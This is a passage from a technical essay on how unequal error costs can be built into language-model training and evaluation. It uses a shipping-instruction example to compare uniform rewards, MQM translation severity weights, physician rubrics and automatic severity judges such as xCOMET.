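Differences between users make the problem worse. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Yang, 2025) compares the average user satisfaction achieved by training on pairwise choices with the best any model could achieve. In the worst case, the best model does about β times as well as one trained by DPO or reinforcement learning from human feedback, where β measures how sharply users' choices respond to differences in quality. If training must also keep the model close to its starting point, the ratio can grow exponentially with β or have no limit, depending on which pairs the raters see. Ordinary data may do much less harm than these worst cases, but they fit the pattern in the formula, where more consistent choices reveal less about how much is at stake.

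### The case for leaving costs out of training

Unequal error costs don't matter for a model that makes no mistakes, because every probability in the expected-cost formula is zero. Some models are close to this on some tasks. In the payment tests by Chen, Hsieh and Fu, the three best models made no payment or budget errors in 80 tasks each, so a heavier penalty for such errors would have had no effect. Eighty tasks are too few to rule out a rare error, though. A model that fails in 3.7 percent of cases still has a 5 percent chance of completing 80 without a failure. At 400 dollars per error, that failure rate would cost almost 15 dollars a task on average.

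A more useful argument for uniform training allows for mistakes. If a model's probabilities are accurate, the costs can wait until someone has to choose an output. Elkan recommends this for classifiers. Suppose crushed lamps cost 380 dollars and unused floor space costs 20, and let q be the probability that the customer wants "Do not stack". Leaving the warning out costs 380q on average, and including it costs 20(1 − q), so the system should include it whenever

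q > 20 / (20 + 380) = 0.05

Next-token training suits this approach because its loss does not depend on how serious each mistake is. If 5 percent of customers who write in a certain way want the warning, the loss is lowest when the model gives the warning a probability of 5 percent.

A developer could get the same decisions by putting the costs into training. The lamps cost 19 times as much as the floor space, so orders that call for the warning would count 19 times. Where the true share is 5 percent, the model would then learn a probability of

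19 × 0.05 / (19 × 0.05 + 0.95) = 0.5

and a system that simply wrote the likelier version would switch to the warning at the same point as before. Elkan proves a general rule of this kind for two-class problems. But the 0.5 no longer says how many customers want the warning. If the warehouse changes from lamps to towels, a developer who kept costs out of training only has to change the threshold, while one who built them in has to retrain the model.

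Elkan also argues that reweighting the training examples makes little difference to standard Bayesian and decision tree classifiers, which is another reason to train on the data as they are. That finding is from 2001 and may not apply to language models. He warns that a common, simple Bayesian classifier gives probabilities that are too extreme, and suggests finding its threshold by experiment.

*Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation* (2023) compares fitting a model directly for the lowest cost with estimating probabilities first and applying costs afterwards. Given enough data, estimating first is better if the truth is among the models that training can reach. Otherwise, fitting for cost is better, because the model has to be wrong somewhere and the costs determine where errors do the least harm. No language model can represent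 exactly what every customer means, so the result doesn't settle the matter in favor of uniform training, though a large model with plenty of data may come close enough.

### When the costs never enter

Applying costs later works only if someone does it, and many systems just write the most likely text. Suppose such a system correctly estimates a 20 percent chance that the customer wants the warning. It leaves the warning out, at an expected cost of 0.2 × 380 = 76 dollars, when including it would have an expected cost of 0.8 × 20 = 16 dollars.

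Drawing a text at random from accurate probabilities can be even worse. Suppose an order says only "Portland", and 90 percent of customers who write this mean Maine and the rest mean Oregon. Always writing "Maine" is wrong for 10 percent of orders. Choosing at random, with "Maine" 90 percent of the time and "Oregon" 10 percent, is wrong for 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 18 percent.

Right-or-wrong training can also distort the probabilities that Elkan's method needs. In the Portland example, the expected reward is 0.9 × π(Maine) + 0.1 × π(Oregon), which is highest when the model always writes "Maine". Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues give the best policy under such a penalty, which multiplies each text's original probability by e^(r/τ), where r is the text's expected reward and τ is the strength of the penalty, and then rescales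 the results to add up to 1. If τ is 0.1, the odds of "Maine" against "Oregon" go from 9 to 1 to about 27,000 to 1. A program that relied on those odds would put the expected cost of writing "Maine" at 1.5 cents, when it is really 40 dollars. So the argument for applying costs later is much stronger for a model that has only had next-token training than for one that has also had a lot of reinforcement learning.

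### When errors compete

Weights matter when avoiding one error makes another more likely, so the other defence of equal penalties, that a model without errors needs no weights, fails in those cases. If an order says only "Portland", no model can be sure which Portland it means, however capable the model is. A short label may have room for the deadline or the warning but not both. A model with a limited number of tokens for reasoning can use them to check the address or to improve the wording. Training a small model to handle one kind of order better may make it worse at another. Elkan describes an extreme case in decision trees, which learning programs often simplify after building them. If one class is rare, the simplified tree may assign every case to the common class, which makes the tree useless when missing the rare class is a serious error.

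Whitfill and Slocum looked for such trade-offs in a DPO training run by following 100 examples that the model did not train on. The average loss fell, but 27 percent of the examples ended with a higher loss than they had started with. Some of that could be noise. Their other experiments show more clearly that weights can decide which examples improve. They asked five raters how much they would pay to get the better of two responses instead of the worse one, and collected more than 25,000 such answers. They then trained one model with ordinary DPO and another to match the amounts:

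| How often the model favoured the better response | Ordinary DPO | Trained on amounts |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs counted equally | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Pairs weighted by the amount | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Pairs that differed in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Pairs that differed in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |

The two models did about equally well when every pair counted the same. The model trained on amounts did better on the pairs that mattered more to the raters, but was somewhat less accurate on style. A company that cared more about wrong destinations than misspellings would want this tradeoff. However, the raters never had to pay, so the amounts may be a poor guide to what they would actually give up.

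Whether severity weights beat uniform ones also depends on the numbers chosen. Ramos and colleagues trained an English-to-French translation model with five different severity maps for the error spans that xCOMET marked. The model's overall xCOMET quality score was 91.07 before this training and ranged from 84.58 to 92.17 after it, depending on the map. A uniform map, which gave every error −1, led to a score of 90.90. A standard map, which gave −1 to minor errors, −5 to major ones and −25 to critical ones, did hardly better, at 91.01. The researchers' own map scored best. It gave 8 points to correct words and 4, 2 and 1 to words in minor, major and critical errors. They attribute its success to the gradual steps between the grades, but the maps also differed in what they gave correct words, so the grading of errors may not explain the whole gap. The experiment is also weak evidence about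 unequal costs, since a measure of average quality can hide a few very serious errors.

### Giving each question its own value

Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Every Question Has Its Own Value*, tested what happens when a right-or-wrong reward takes stated values into account. They used exam questions, since examiners have already decided how many points each one is worth. A wrong answer earns 0, and a correct one earns

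s = 1 + min(10v, 1)

where v is the question's share of the exam's total points. In a 100-point exam, a correct answer to a 2-point question earns 1.2. A 10-point question earns 2, and so does a 25-point question, because the formula stops there. Yu and colleagues set the minimum at 1 so that the model would still learn to answer cheap questions, and the maximum at 2 to keep large rewards from making training unstable.

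They trained two Qwen2.5 models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, on 100,000 questions, mostly in Chinese, and tested them on 8,000 questions from other exams. A larger language model compared the answers with expert-written ones. The table shows averages over three reinforcement learning algorithms.

| | 7 billion, equal credit | 7 billion, by value | 32 billion, equal credit | 32 billion, by value |
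|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered correctly | 65.1% | 66.0% | 69.7% | 71.5% |
| Share of the total value earned | 55.9% | 57.9% | 59.5% | 62.3% |
| Average length of answer, in tokens | 201.8 | 90.5 | 246.9 | 98.6 |

The share of value earned rose for both models with all three algorithms. Accuracy rose by an average of 2.4 percentage points on the most valuable fifth of the questions and by about 1 point on the least valuable fifth. Since the models also improved on the least valuable questions, shifting effort towards more valuable ones can't explain the whole gain.

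Yu and colleagues also tested whether larger rewards alone would have had the same effect. With one of the algorithms, the smaller model earned 56.7 percent of the value when trained with equal credit and 58.9 percent when trained with the true values. It earned 55.1 percent when every reward was multiplied by 1.2, and 57.4 percent when the values were shuffled at random among the questions. These controls support their explanation, but other results suggest a good deal of chance variation. Replacing the 10 in the formula with 1, 5, 15 or 20 gave 58.1, 56.8, 58.1 and 56.8 percent, with no clear pattern and differences not much smaller than the gain from using the true values. Using the true values improved results in all six pairings of model and algorithm, which is better evidence than any single comparison.

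The method weights questions, but every wrong answer to a question still earns zero. In Yu and colleagues' derivation, s multiplies the push on every token of an answer equally. If an order for lamps had s = 2, the push against "catrons" in the earlier example would double from −0.088 to −0.176, and the push against "Oregon" from −0.018 to −0.035. The model would learn more from orders for lamps than from orders for towels, but in both, the push against the misspelling would still be five times as large as the push against the wrong destination.

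## How is the severity of an error turned into a number?

In most severity maps, a person or a model grades each error, and a table converts the grade into points. The best-known table is part of Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a scheme from a research project funded by the European Union. Translation companies use MQM to score human and machine translations. Ramos and colleagues tried a map with MQM's weights of −1, −5 and −25 in training.

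An MQM grader marks the error span, names the type of error and grades it. An early list of types, QTLaunchPad's *Multidimensional Quality Metric Quality Issue Types* (2013), contains a close relative of the wrong Portland: a text mentions Dublin, Ohio, and the translation says Dublin, Ireland. In another of its examples, a warning not to give more than 200 mg of a medicine becomes a warning not to give less. Lommel, Gladkoff and colleagues (2024), in *The Multi-Range Theory of Translation Quality Measurement*, define the grades roughly as follows and give their default weights:

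| Grade | Meaning | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | A matter of preference, or not the translator's fault | 0 |
| Minor | Limited effect on how well the text serves its purpose | 1 |
| Major | Readers may seriously misunderstand the text or be unable to rely on it | 5 |
| Critical | The whole text is unfit for its purpose, or someone risks serious physical, financial or reputational harm | 25 |

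The score then follows from two formulas:

penalty = sum over all errors of (severity weight × type weight)

score = 100 × (1 − penalty / number of words)

The type weight is normally 1. A company that translates contracts can raise it for accuracy errors, and one that translates advertisements can raise it for style errors.

### Two translations scored by hand

Suppose the customer wrote the shipping order in Spanish: "Envíen 40 cajas a Portland, Maine, para el viernes. No apilar." The order has eleven words, and MQM usually counts the words of the original.

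| Translation | Errors | Penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Send 40 catrons to Portland, Maine, by friday. Do not stack." | Two minor | 2 × 1 = 2 | 100 × (1 − 2/11) = 81.8 |
| "Send 40 cartons to Portland, Oregon, by Friday. Do not stack." | One critical | 1 × 25 = 25 | 100 × (1 − 25/11) = −127.3 |

The better translation gets the higher score, but both fail. A typical pass mark is 99, which allows ten penalty points per thousand words, but two slips in eleven words come to 182 points per thousand. Lommel and colleagues warn against judging quality from samples shorter than about 250 words, because the result is too uncertain. Gladkoff, Han and Gasova (2025), in *Non-Linear Scoring Model for Translation Quality Evaluation*, add that the formula is too harsh on samples shorter than the length it was set for and too lenient on longer ones.

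Dividing by length also causes a problem when the score is used as a reward. "Oregon" takes 227 points off an eleven-word instruction but only 5 points off a 500-word letter containing the same instruction, although the cartons go to the wrong state in both cases. A developer can avoid this by using the penalty without dividing it by length.

Some programs, such as the translation tool translate5, also keep the score from going below zero. An instruction with the wrong state then gets 0, and so does one that also lacks the "not", so fixing only one of the two errors would not raise a model's score.

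The result also depends heavily on the grade. A grader who knows what freight costs will probably call "Oregon" critical. Another grader, who sees a sentence with one wrong word, may call the error major, which makes the penalty 5 and the score 54.5.

### Where 1, 5 and 25 came from

Lommel, Uszkoreit and Burchardt (2014) describe two predecessors of MQM in *Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM)*. The LISA QA Model, from an association of companies that adapt products for foreign markets, had 25 types of error. SAE J2450, from the American automotive engineers' society, had seven. Both graded errors by severity, so that a misspelling such as "recieve" counted for less than a missing "not" in a critical instruction.

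A LISA evaluation gives a minor error 1 point and a major error 5, according to the documentation of XTM, another translation tool. In J2450, a wrong term gets 5 points if it is serious and 2 if it is minor, according to EC Innovations' *J2450*. MQM grew out of an unfinished revision of the LISA model, so its 5 points for a major error may simply come from LISA.

The early MQM standard was much steeper, though. Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, report that it recommended weights of 0, 1, 10 and 100. They wanted weights that would reliably rank ten translation systems in each of two language pairs. They fixed a minor error at 1, tried weights from 1 to 10 for a major one, and drew repeated samples of the data to see how much the ranking changed. A weight of 5 for major errors gave the best balance between keeping the ranking stable and telling the systems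 apart.

They dropped the critical grade because they expected graders of general text to disagree about it. They instead used 25 for a segment (usually a sentence) too garbled for anyone to pick out individual errors. Graders could mark at most five errors per segment, so 25 was also the worst score that ordinary errors could produce. This scheme gives "Oregon" 5 penalty points, the same as any other major error.

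Lommel and colleagues quote a large buyer of translations that instead based its weights on its evaluators' past decisions. The evaluators had long marked errors but accepted or rejected each text on overall impression, failing some with two or three errors and passing some with twenty. The buyer worked out how many errors, on average, separated the texts that passed from those that failed, tried several sets of weights to see which came closest to that threshold, and tested the best set on new translations. Evaluators then said whether the scores matched their own impressions.

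Freitag and colleagues fitted their weights to the ranking of systems, and the buyer fitted its weights to evaluators' opinions. Neither compared the penalties with the money, health or time that people lost because of errors. Lommel and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the weights should rise exponentially to reflect growing risk, but a critical error could count 25 times or 2,500 times as much as a minor one under that rule.

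The ranking test also could not have settled how many minor errors equal one major error, which a company needs to know if it wants to trade one against the other. When Freitag and colleagues counted only major errors, they got almost the same order of systems as with the full score, so their conclusions depended little on that ratio.

Other users of the scheme have chosen different numbers. Lokalise, a translation platform, deducts 5, 25 and 75 points. An example in Phrase's *CAT Editors* gives a minor error 1 point and a critical error 10, and doubles the points for accuracy errors.

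| Scheme | Mildest penalty | Heaviest penalty | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early MQM standard | 1 | 100 | 100 to 1 |
| MQM default in 2024 | 1 | 25 | 25 to 1 |
| Lokalise | 5 | 75 | 15 to 1 |
| Phrase, error of accuracy | 2 | 20 | 10 to 1 |
| Freitag and colleagues, without garbled segments | 0.1 for minor punctuation, otherwise 1 | 5 | 50 to 1 or 5 to 1 |
| SAE J2450, wrong term | 2 | 5 | 2.5 to 1 |

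A spread from 2.5 to 100 would be surprising if these schemes all estimated the same quantity. Some of the spread is reasonable, since SAE International's *J2450_201608 Translation Quality Metric* (2016) covers only vehicle service information and excludes style. But this narrow purpose doesn't explain why J2450 has the smallest ratio, because a misread brake manual can kill someone. Habit may explain part of the spread. The project behind MQM found that inertia often led organisations to keep a scheme designed for one job, even when it had problems.

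### How far MQM graders agree

Freitag and colleagues had six professional translators for each language pair grade the same ten systems, with roughly equal workloads. The translators' average penalties ranged from 1.69 to 2.45 points per segment for English into German, and from 3.50 to 6.27 for Chinese into English, where the strictest grader took off 1.8 times as much as the most lenient. The graders worked on different selections of documents, which may account for some of the gap.

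*Error Analysis Prompting Enables Human-Like Translation Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2023) cites pairwise agreement between graders of about 0.58 for English into German and 0.41 for Chinese into English, and notes that this is much better than with simpler rating methods. Al Sharou and Specia's translators agreed better on which sentences had critical errors, but mostly when the errors involved abuse, which is easy to recognise.

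Lommel and colleagues think low agreement on single sentences is unavoidable because readers interpret language differently. They recommend samples of more than 200 sentences. Training averages over many texts, so random disagreement partly cancels out, but a bias shared by most graders does not. If most graders call "Oregon" a major error because the sentence reads well, more grading will produce the same wrong weight.

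### Points from physicians, letters from hospitals

HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025, tests models on 5,000 conversations about health. Physicians wrote the criteria for judging the answers and gave each one between −10 and 10 points. Answers gain points for what a good reply should contain and lose them for harmful or unsuitable content. An answer's score is its total divided by the highest possible total.

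A physician-style rubric for the shipping instruction might give 10 points for the right state, −10 for a wrong one and 1 for correct spelling. Compared with a correct instruction, writing "Oregon" then loses 20 points, leaving the state out loses 10, and writing "catrons" loses 1. An advantage over a list of penalties is that the designer has to decide how many points an omission loses, and can make it lose fewer than a false statement. But whole-number points from −10 to 10 can't produce a ratio of 400 to 1 unless several criteria cover the same mistake.

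OpenAI checked how well its automatic grader matched physicians' judgements of whether an answer met a criterion. This check does not measure whether two physicians would have given the criterion the same number of points.

Hospitals grade the harm from an error after it happens. One widely used American scale for medication errors comes from the National Coordinating Council for Medication Error Reporting and Prevention. It runs from A, for circumstances that could lead to an error, to I, for an error that may have contributed to a death. The staff who review an incident choose the letter, and they can disagree about whether the drug or the illness harmed the patient.

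An overdose belongs in category B if a nurse intercepts it, and in category I if it reaches a patient and kills them. That distinction makes sense for a hospital counting injuries, but a model that writes the wrong dose makes the same mistake in both cases. A training penalty should reflect the average harm over all such cases, including those where a nurse catches the error. The categories also have no numerical values, so someone would still have to decide how many category B errors equal one category I error.

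### Engineers' ratings

In failure mode and effects analysis, engineers list the ways a product can fail and rate each from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection. They multiply the three ratings to decide what to fix first. With invented ratings for the warehouse example, "catrons" might get 1 × 8 × 2 = 16 and "Oregon" 8 × 3 × 8 = 192, which is 12 times as high.

The product resembles the expected-cost formula, which multiplies a probability, a loss and the chance that nobody notices. However, the ratings only give an order. Severity 8 here represents a loss of 500 dollars and severity 1 a loss of 1 dollar, but the product counts the larger loss as only 8 times the smaller, which understates the ratio by a factor of more than sixty. Multiplication can also rank a fatal fault below a nuisance. A rare fatal fault rated 10 × 1 × 3 gets 30 points, while a nuisance rated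 3 × 5 × 4 gets 60. In 2019 the American and German car industry associations replaced the product in their joint handbook with a table of priorities that puts severity first. Engineers usually settle their ratings in discussion, so the finished sheet doesn't show how much they disagreed.

A training weight should also leave out how often an error occurs. During reinforcement learning, a model that often writes "catrons" is penalized often, so a weight that included frequency would count frequency twice. That would worsen the imbalance described earlier, in which training pushes hardest against whatever is common.

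### Deriving weights from losses

A company that knows roughly what its errors cost can skip the grades and use the costs themselves as weights. If putting an error right in time is free, the weight is the loss if someone acts on the error times the chance that nobody notices it. The ratio between two weights then depends on the reader. Suppose a program that prints labels stops at an unknown word, and the delay costs 50 dollars:

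| Reader | "catrons" | "Portland, Oregon" | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk with only the text | 1 dollar | 500 × 0.8 = 400 dollars | 400 to 1 |
| Dispatcher with the address on screen | 1 dollar | 500 × 0.1 = 50 dollars | 50 to 1 |
| Program that prints labels unchecked | 50 dollars | 500 × 1 = 500 dollars | 10 to 1 |

MQM's 25 to 1 is sixteen times too small for the clerk and two and a half times too large for the program.

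The difference can reverse a decision. Suppose two of the models from the first worked example each write 1,000 instructions. Model A makes 19 misspellings and sends one order to the wrong Portland, while the other model makes 200 misspellings and gets every city right. With MQM's weights, Model A looks better, with 19 + 25 = 44 penalty points against 200. In money, Model A's errors cost 419 dollars and the other model's cost 200. The two models tie when a wrong city counts as much as 181 misspellings, and above that ratio the other model is better. A company that is sure its own ratio is well above 181 can therefore choose the other model without knowing the exact figure.

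A manager can look up the loss in freight bills and run a test to estimate the chance that nobody notices the error. If the manager puts 50 wrong destinations into practice orders and the clerk catches 10, the true detection rate is probably between 11 and 33 percent, which puts the cost between about 335 and 445 dollars. The cost of the misspelling is the least reliable figure in the ratio. If "catrons" wastes 50 cents of the clerk's time instead of a dollar, the ratio doubles to 800 to 1, even though the cost of the wrong city is the same. It is therefore safer to write the table in dollars and calculate ratios only when they are needed.

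Doubtful cases also need more care when the ratio between weights is large. According to Milestone Localization's *Introduction to SAE J2450*, evaluators who can't tell whether an error is serious or minor must call it serious. This rule inflates the penalty only modestly when the weights are 5 and 2, since an error with even odds of being serious gets 5 instead of the average, 3.5. But if the weights were 400 and 1, an error with a 1 percent chance of being grave would get 400 instead of about 5.

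### Grades are an order, not a measurement

Calling one error major and another critical shows which is worse, but not by how much. Adding the grades up treats them as amounts, which nothing in the grading supports. A finer scale does not solve this. In *RUBRIC-MQM*, Kim (2025) had a language model score each error span out of 100 instead of choosing between major and minor, and the totals matched people's ratings of whole sentences better than an earlier method's did. That match does not show that the scores measure amounts of damage, because people's ratings of a sentence don't measure them either.

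The objection is correct, but it applies equally to uniform scoring, which sets the ratio at 1 to 1. Anyone who adds up errors has to choose how much each kind counts relative to the others. The objection does justify trying a range of weights to see whether the decision changes, as in the comparison that depended on the figure 181.

### The same error in different documents

The mistaken instruction "Do stack" ruins a shipment of lamps but doesn't harm towels. Translation researchers have long accepted that an error's severity depends on how the text is used. Transius, a centre for legal translation at the University of Geneva, notes beside its severity scale that the penalty for a type of error may vary with context and purpose. QTLaunchPad gives the example of a text explaining that Hungarians put the family name first. A translator who omits the explanation from a Hungarian version has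 made no error, because Hungarian readers already know this.

*Quality Fit for Purpose* (Cabeça, Buchicchio and colleagues, 2023) describes how the translation company Unbabel keeps a separate list of "business critical errors", which can harm a customer's business however good the language is. The list depends on how the translation will be used and which of five quality levels the customer expects. It includes wrong cities, currencies and dates, as well as the wrong level of formality. Overly familiar language matters in a customer support chat, for example, but would hardly bother a warehouse clerk.

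Companies often adjust the pass mark instead. In an example from Lommel and colleagues, a buyer of legal translations might allow five penalty points per thousand words, while a buyer of technical advice exchanged between users might allow 28. A lower limit makes the test stricter for every error, so a wrong name in a contract still counts only as much as five or 25 misspellings. To change that ratio, the buyer has to change the weights. For the warehouse, the simplest solution is one table for fragile goods and another for the rest.

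### Many small errors against one disaster

With MQM's weights, 26 misspellings outweigh one critical error. This is plainly wrong for the clerk, because 26 misspellings cost 26 dollars and one wrong state costs 400. The fault is in the weights. Adding the penalties is still sound, because if the prices are right, 401 misspellings do cost more than one wrong state.

Many companies add a rule that a single critical error fails the whole text, so that they don't accept a text with such an error because the rest of it is good. As a training signal, this rule has the same weakness as any right-or-wrong reward.

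Adding penalties also goes wrong when errors are not independent. The glossary in W3C's *MQM Terminology* includes an option to count a repeated error at a reduced rate. That suits "catrons", since a clerk who has worked it out once will have little trouble with it again, but not "Oregon", because 26 labels with the wrong state send 26 shipments to the wrong state.

Evaluators' impressions are not simply additive either. The buyer quoted by Lommel and colleagues would fail a one-page translation for one major error, but would fail a seven-page translation for three or four rather than seven. Lommel and colleagues therefore propose a curve on which tolerance for errors grows more slowly than the length of the text. This curve may predict well whether a reader will lose patience with a document, but it does not fit freight bills, because seven misdirected shipments cost about seven times as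 much as one.

### Whose loss counts

The people who set the weights rarely suffer from the errors. Translation buyers and their suppliers negotiate MQM tables, physicians wrote HealthBench's points, and engineers rate their own products. Lommel and Melby (2015), in *Assessing Translation Quality with Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM)*, advise companies to choose error types that "correlate with user needs and KPIs" (a company's own measures of performance). User needs and KPIs can conflict. If the contract makes the customer pay for the trip to Oregon and back, the warehouse records no loss, and a weight based on its recorded losses would be close to zero. The customer still loses 500 dollars, and the organiser of the weekend fair, who never saw the instruction, has an empty stall.

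One method is to add up the losses of everyone affected, as the definition of cost used here requires. This works fairly well for freight, where each party can show an invoice, but badly for the worker whom police arrested over a mistranslated greeting. He had no part in choosing the system's weights, and a day in custody has no agreed price. Publishing the table of weights would at least let people like him see how little such an error counted, and object.

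## Can automatic judges see the errors that matter?

A severity map affects training only if something finds the errors it penalizes. Human graders are too slow and expensive for this. In *Beyond Prompts* (Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues, 2026), professional linguists typically needed 14 minutes to mark the errors in one translated passage. Having one linguist mark 10,000 passages would cost about $49,000, compared with $85 for a language model. Developers therefore use a severity judge, a model or program that finds errors in a text and grades their severity.

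### How a severity judge works

Some judges label a text word by word. xCOMET, which Ramos and colleagues used as a source of reward, processes the whole translation and classifies each token as part of an error or not. Neighbouring tokens with the same label form an error span. *Automatic Labelling of Speech Translation Errors* (2026) gives the labels as minor, major and critical. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) describes versions with 3.5 and 10.7 billion parameters, trained on translations that people had marked under the MQM scheme. xCOMET can compare a translation with the original, a human translation or both.

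Given "Send 40 catrons to Portland, Oregon", a good judge of this kind would label "catrons" a minor error and "Oregon" a critical one. It needs the customer's order to tell that "Oregon" is wrong.

Other judges write out a list of errors. A developer gives a language model the original, the translation, definitions of the grades and perhaps a few marked examples, and asks it to quote and grade each error. A quotation can be ambiguous, though. If a delivery note mentions Oregon twice and only one mention is wrong, quoting "Oregon" doesn't show which. In *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval*, Juraska, Domhan and colleagues (2025) trained their judge to quote the surrounding words as well.

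Both kinds of judge have trouble marking omissions, because missing words have no span. In "Do stack", where "not" is missing, a judge can mark the two words that remain, but when an instruction is missing its deadline, there is nothing to mark. One team in the 2025 WMT competition had its model insert an empty tag where something was missing. For the 2026 competition, WMT (2026) added a separate field where a judge reports a minor or major omission anywhere in the passage.

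### How many severe errors do judges find?

Popov and colleagues tested judges on 600 translations from English into Russian, most of them by recent language models or commercial translation services. Three experts independently marked the errors in each translation and graded them from 1 to 5. The researchers compared every judge with two of the experts and used the third as a human competitor. An error counted as found if the span marked by the judge shared at least one character with the span marked by an expert. The table covers severe errors, graded 4 or 5.

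| Judge | Share of severe errors found | Share of its "severe" flags that matched a severe error |
|---|---|---|
| Three language models, reports merged | 82.0% | 70.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 74.7% | 63.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 72.2% | 68.3% |
| Third expert | 65.3% | 65.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 60.7% | 15.3% |
| xCOMET, larger version | 33.5% | 36.8% |

The best language models found more of the severe errors than another expert did, while xCOMET found a third of them. DeepSeek-V3.2 flagged about six severe errors per passage, while the experts marked about one. The prompt mattered as much as the model. With an older, widely used prompt, GPT-5.4 found only 45 percent of the severe errors. The better prompt was short and included two examples whose errors several experts had discussed and agreed on.

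These figures measure agreement with experts who often disagreed with each other, so some of the "false" flags may be real errors that the two reference experts missed. The figures are also weak evidence about shipping instructions. The two experts together marked 10.6 errors per passage, including 6.1 in fluency, 0.3 in names and 0.01 omissions. A judge could have missed every wrong name and still found most of the severe errors.

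Finding an error is also easier than grading it. GPT-5.4 found 74.7 percent of the severe errors but graded only 61.3 percent at 3 or higher, where 3 is one grade below severe. For the third expert, the shares were 65.3 and 54.0 percent. Suppose a developer used GPT-5.4 with MQM's weights of 1 for minor errors and 5 for major ones. At most 61.3 percent of the severe errors would get 5 points, another 13.4 percent would get at most 1, and the rest would get none. The average penalty for a severe error would then be at most about 3.2 points, instead of the 5 in the table of weights.

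### The WMT competitions

WMT's 2021 competition covered critical errors in five categories, but the newer ones use only two grades. WMT (2025) defined a major error as one that affects meaning or usability without making the text unusable. In 2026, an error is major if it confuses the meaning or misrepresents the original. Both definitions include writing "Oregon" for "Maine", but they also include a muddled phrase that doesn't change what the clerk does. Without a critical grade, the newer competitions can't show whether a judge picks out the errors that do the most harm.

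Severity does have some effect under the 2026 rules. When the organisers measure how well a judge finds errors, they count a minor error a quarter as much as a major one. They also convert each list of errors into a score, starting at 100 and subtracting 10 points for each major error and 2.5 for each minor one. An instruction with the wrong state would therefore get 90, the same as one with four misspellings. The results are due at the conference in Budapest at the end of October 2026.

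In 2025, Lavie and colleagues compared the error spans marked by automatic judges with those marked by humans, character by character, giving half credit where the judge got the severity wrong. They scored each judge by F1, which combines the share of its marked text that was actually wrong with the share of all errors that it marked. On a scale from 0 to 100, the best judge, Juraska and colleagues' GemSpanEval, averaged 13.5 and the larger xCOMET 12.6. A second human annotator averaged 47.5 on the 14 language pairs that had one.

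That gap exaggerates the annotators' advantage on ordinary translations. In some languages, such as Maasai, whole passages were often wrong, and two people who each mark an entire passage agree almost perfectly. The second annotator scored 93.4 for Maasai but only 12.3 for Chinese, where the best automatic judge in the competition scored 8.9, and 12.0 for Japanese, where the best scored 10.1.

Popov and colleagues' results look so much better partly because they counted a single shared character as a match and reported severe errors separately. Counting any overlap is more useful for a penalty on the whole text, since marking "Portland, Oregon" lowers the instruction's score just as marking "Oregon" does. They also ran their GPT-5.4 judge on Italian translations from the 2025 competition. It found 74 percent of the major errors, twice the share that a second annotator found, but only 12 percent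 of all its flags matched an error the first annotator had marked. Annotators in that competition marked far fewer errors than Popov's experts, so the true share of false alarms is uncertain. Still, a judge that finds most of the major errors may also flag a lot of acceptable text.

### Tests that change one detail

Because a seriously misleading sentence in otherwise fluent output can get "hidden in the average", WMT (2025) invites researchers to submit specialised test suites.

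A simple way to test a judge is to change one number, name or negation in a correct text and check whether the score drops. For the warehouse, a tester would replace "Maine" with "Oregon", turn 40 into 400 and delete "not", each in a separate copy. Checking only for a drop makes the test too easy. BLEU passes because every edit lowers its score, yet it penalises a harmless change of word order more heavily than "Do stack". The test should therefore include harmless edits, such as "catrons" and the reordered sentence, and require a smaller drop for them. It also needs plenty of unaltered texts to measure how often the judge raises a false alarm.

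Lavie and colleagues report that, in the specialised tests of the 2025 competition, some judges gave good scores to fluent text with irrelevant content, and that scores were unstable for poor or unusual translations.

Lavie and colleagues also checked whether judges could recognise catastrophic translations, defined as those a human annotator had scored below 10 out of 100. Many of these were in the wrong language, dialect or script, such as Serbian in Latin instead of Cyrillic letters. For Serbian, the second annotator reached an F1 of 86 percent, GPT-4.1 reached 74, and an older relative of xCOMET reached 42. For Egyptian Arabic, GPT-4.1 reached 84 percent, but a control program given only the original text, without the translation, reached 76. So many of the Arabic translations were catastrophic that flagging nearly all of them gave a respectable score. When the error is rare, flagging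 too much lowers the score.

### Eighteen deserved penalties and two hundred undeserved ones

Suppose a model writes 10,000 shipping instructions and 20 of them name the wrong destination. An automatic judge catches 90 percent of these errors and wrongly flags 2 percent of the good instructions.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 20 wrong destinations | 18 | 2 |
| 9,980 right destinations | About 200 | About 9,780 |

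Only 18 of the 218 flags, or 8 percent, are correct. For at least half to be correct, the judge could wrongly flag no more than 18 good instructions, or 0.18 percent. This is consistent with GPT-5.4's 63.5 percent in Popov's test, because the experts in that test marked about one severe error per passage, whereas this model sends one order in 500 to the wrong place. The rarer an error is, the larger the share of flags that are false alarms, even if the judge works just as well.

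A judge like this is still very useful for checking finished instructions. Calling the customer about all 218 flagged orders costs 436 dollars and prevents 18 errors that would have cost 7,200 dollars. The same flags cause more trouble in training. If a wrong destination carries a penalty of 400 points, the model receives 7,200 points of deserved penalties and about 80,000 points of undeserved ones.

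The damage from undeserved penalties depends on where they fall. If they fall at random, a correct instruction loses 0.02 × 400 = 8 points on average and a wrong destination loses 0.9 × 400 = 360. The difference is 352 points instead of 400, so training still moves the model in the right direction on average. It takes many examples, though, because undeserved penalties turn up more often than wrong destinations. If the model makes eight attempts at each order, about 15 percent of the groups will contain a correct instruction with an undeserved penalty, and fewer than 2 percent will contain a wrong destination.

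False alarms that have something in common are much worse. Suppose 400 of the 10,000 orders really are for Portland, Oregon, and the judge wrongly flags half of them because it has mostly seen "Oregon" used by mistake. These 200 false alarms are still 2 percent of orders, but a correct "Oregon" now loses 200 points on average. More examples won't average this out, and the model may learn to avoid naming Oregon at all. A developer should read a sample of the false alarms before training and look for a shared feature, even when the overall rate is low.

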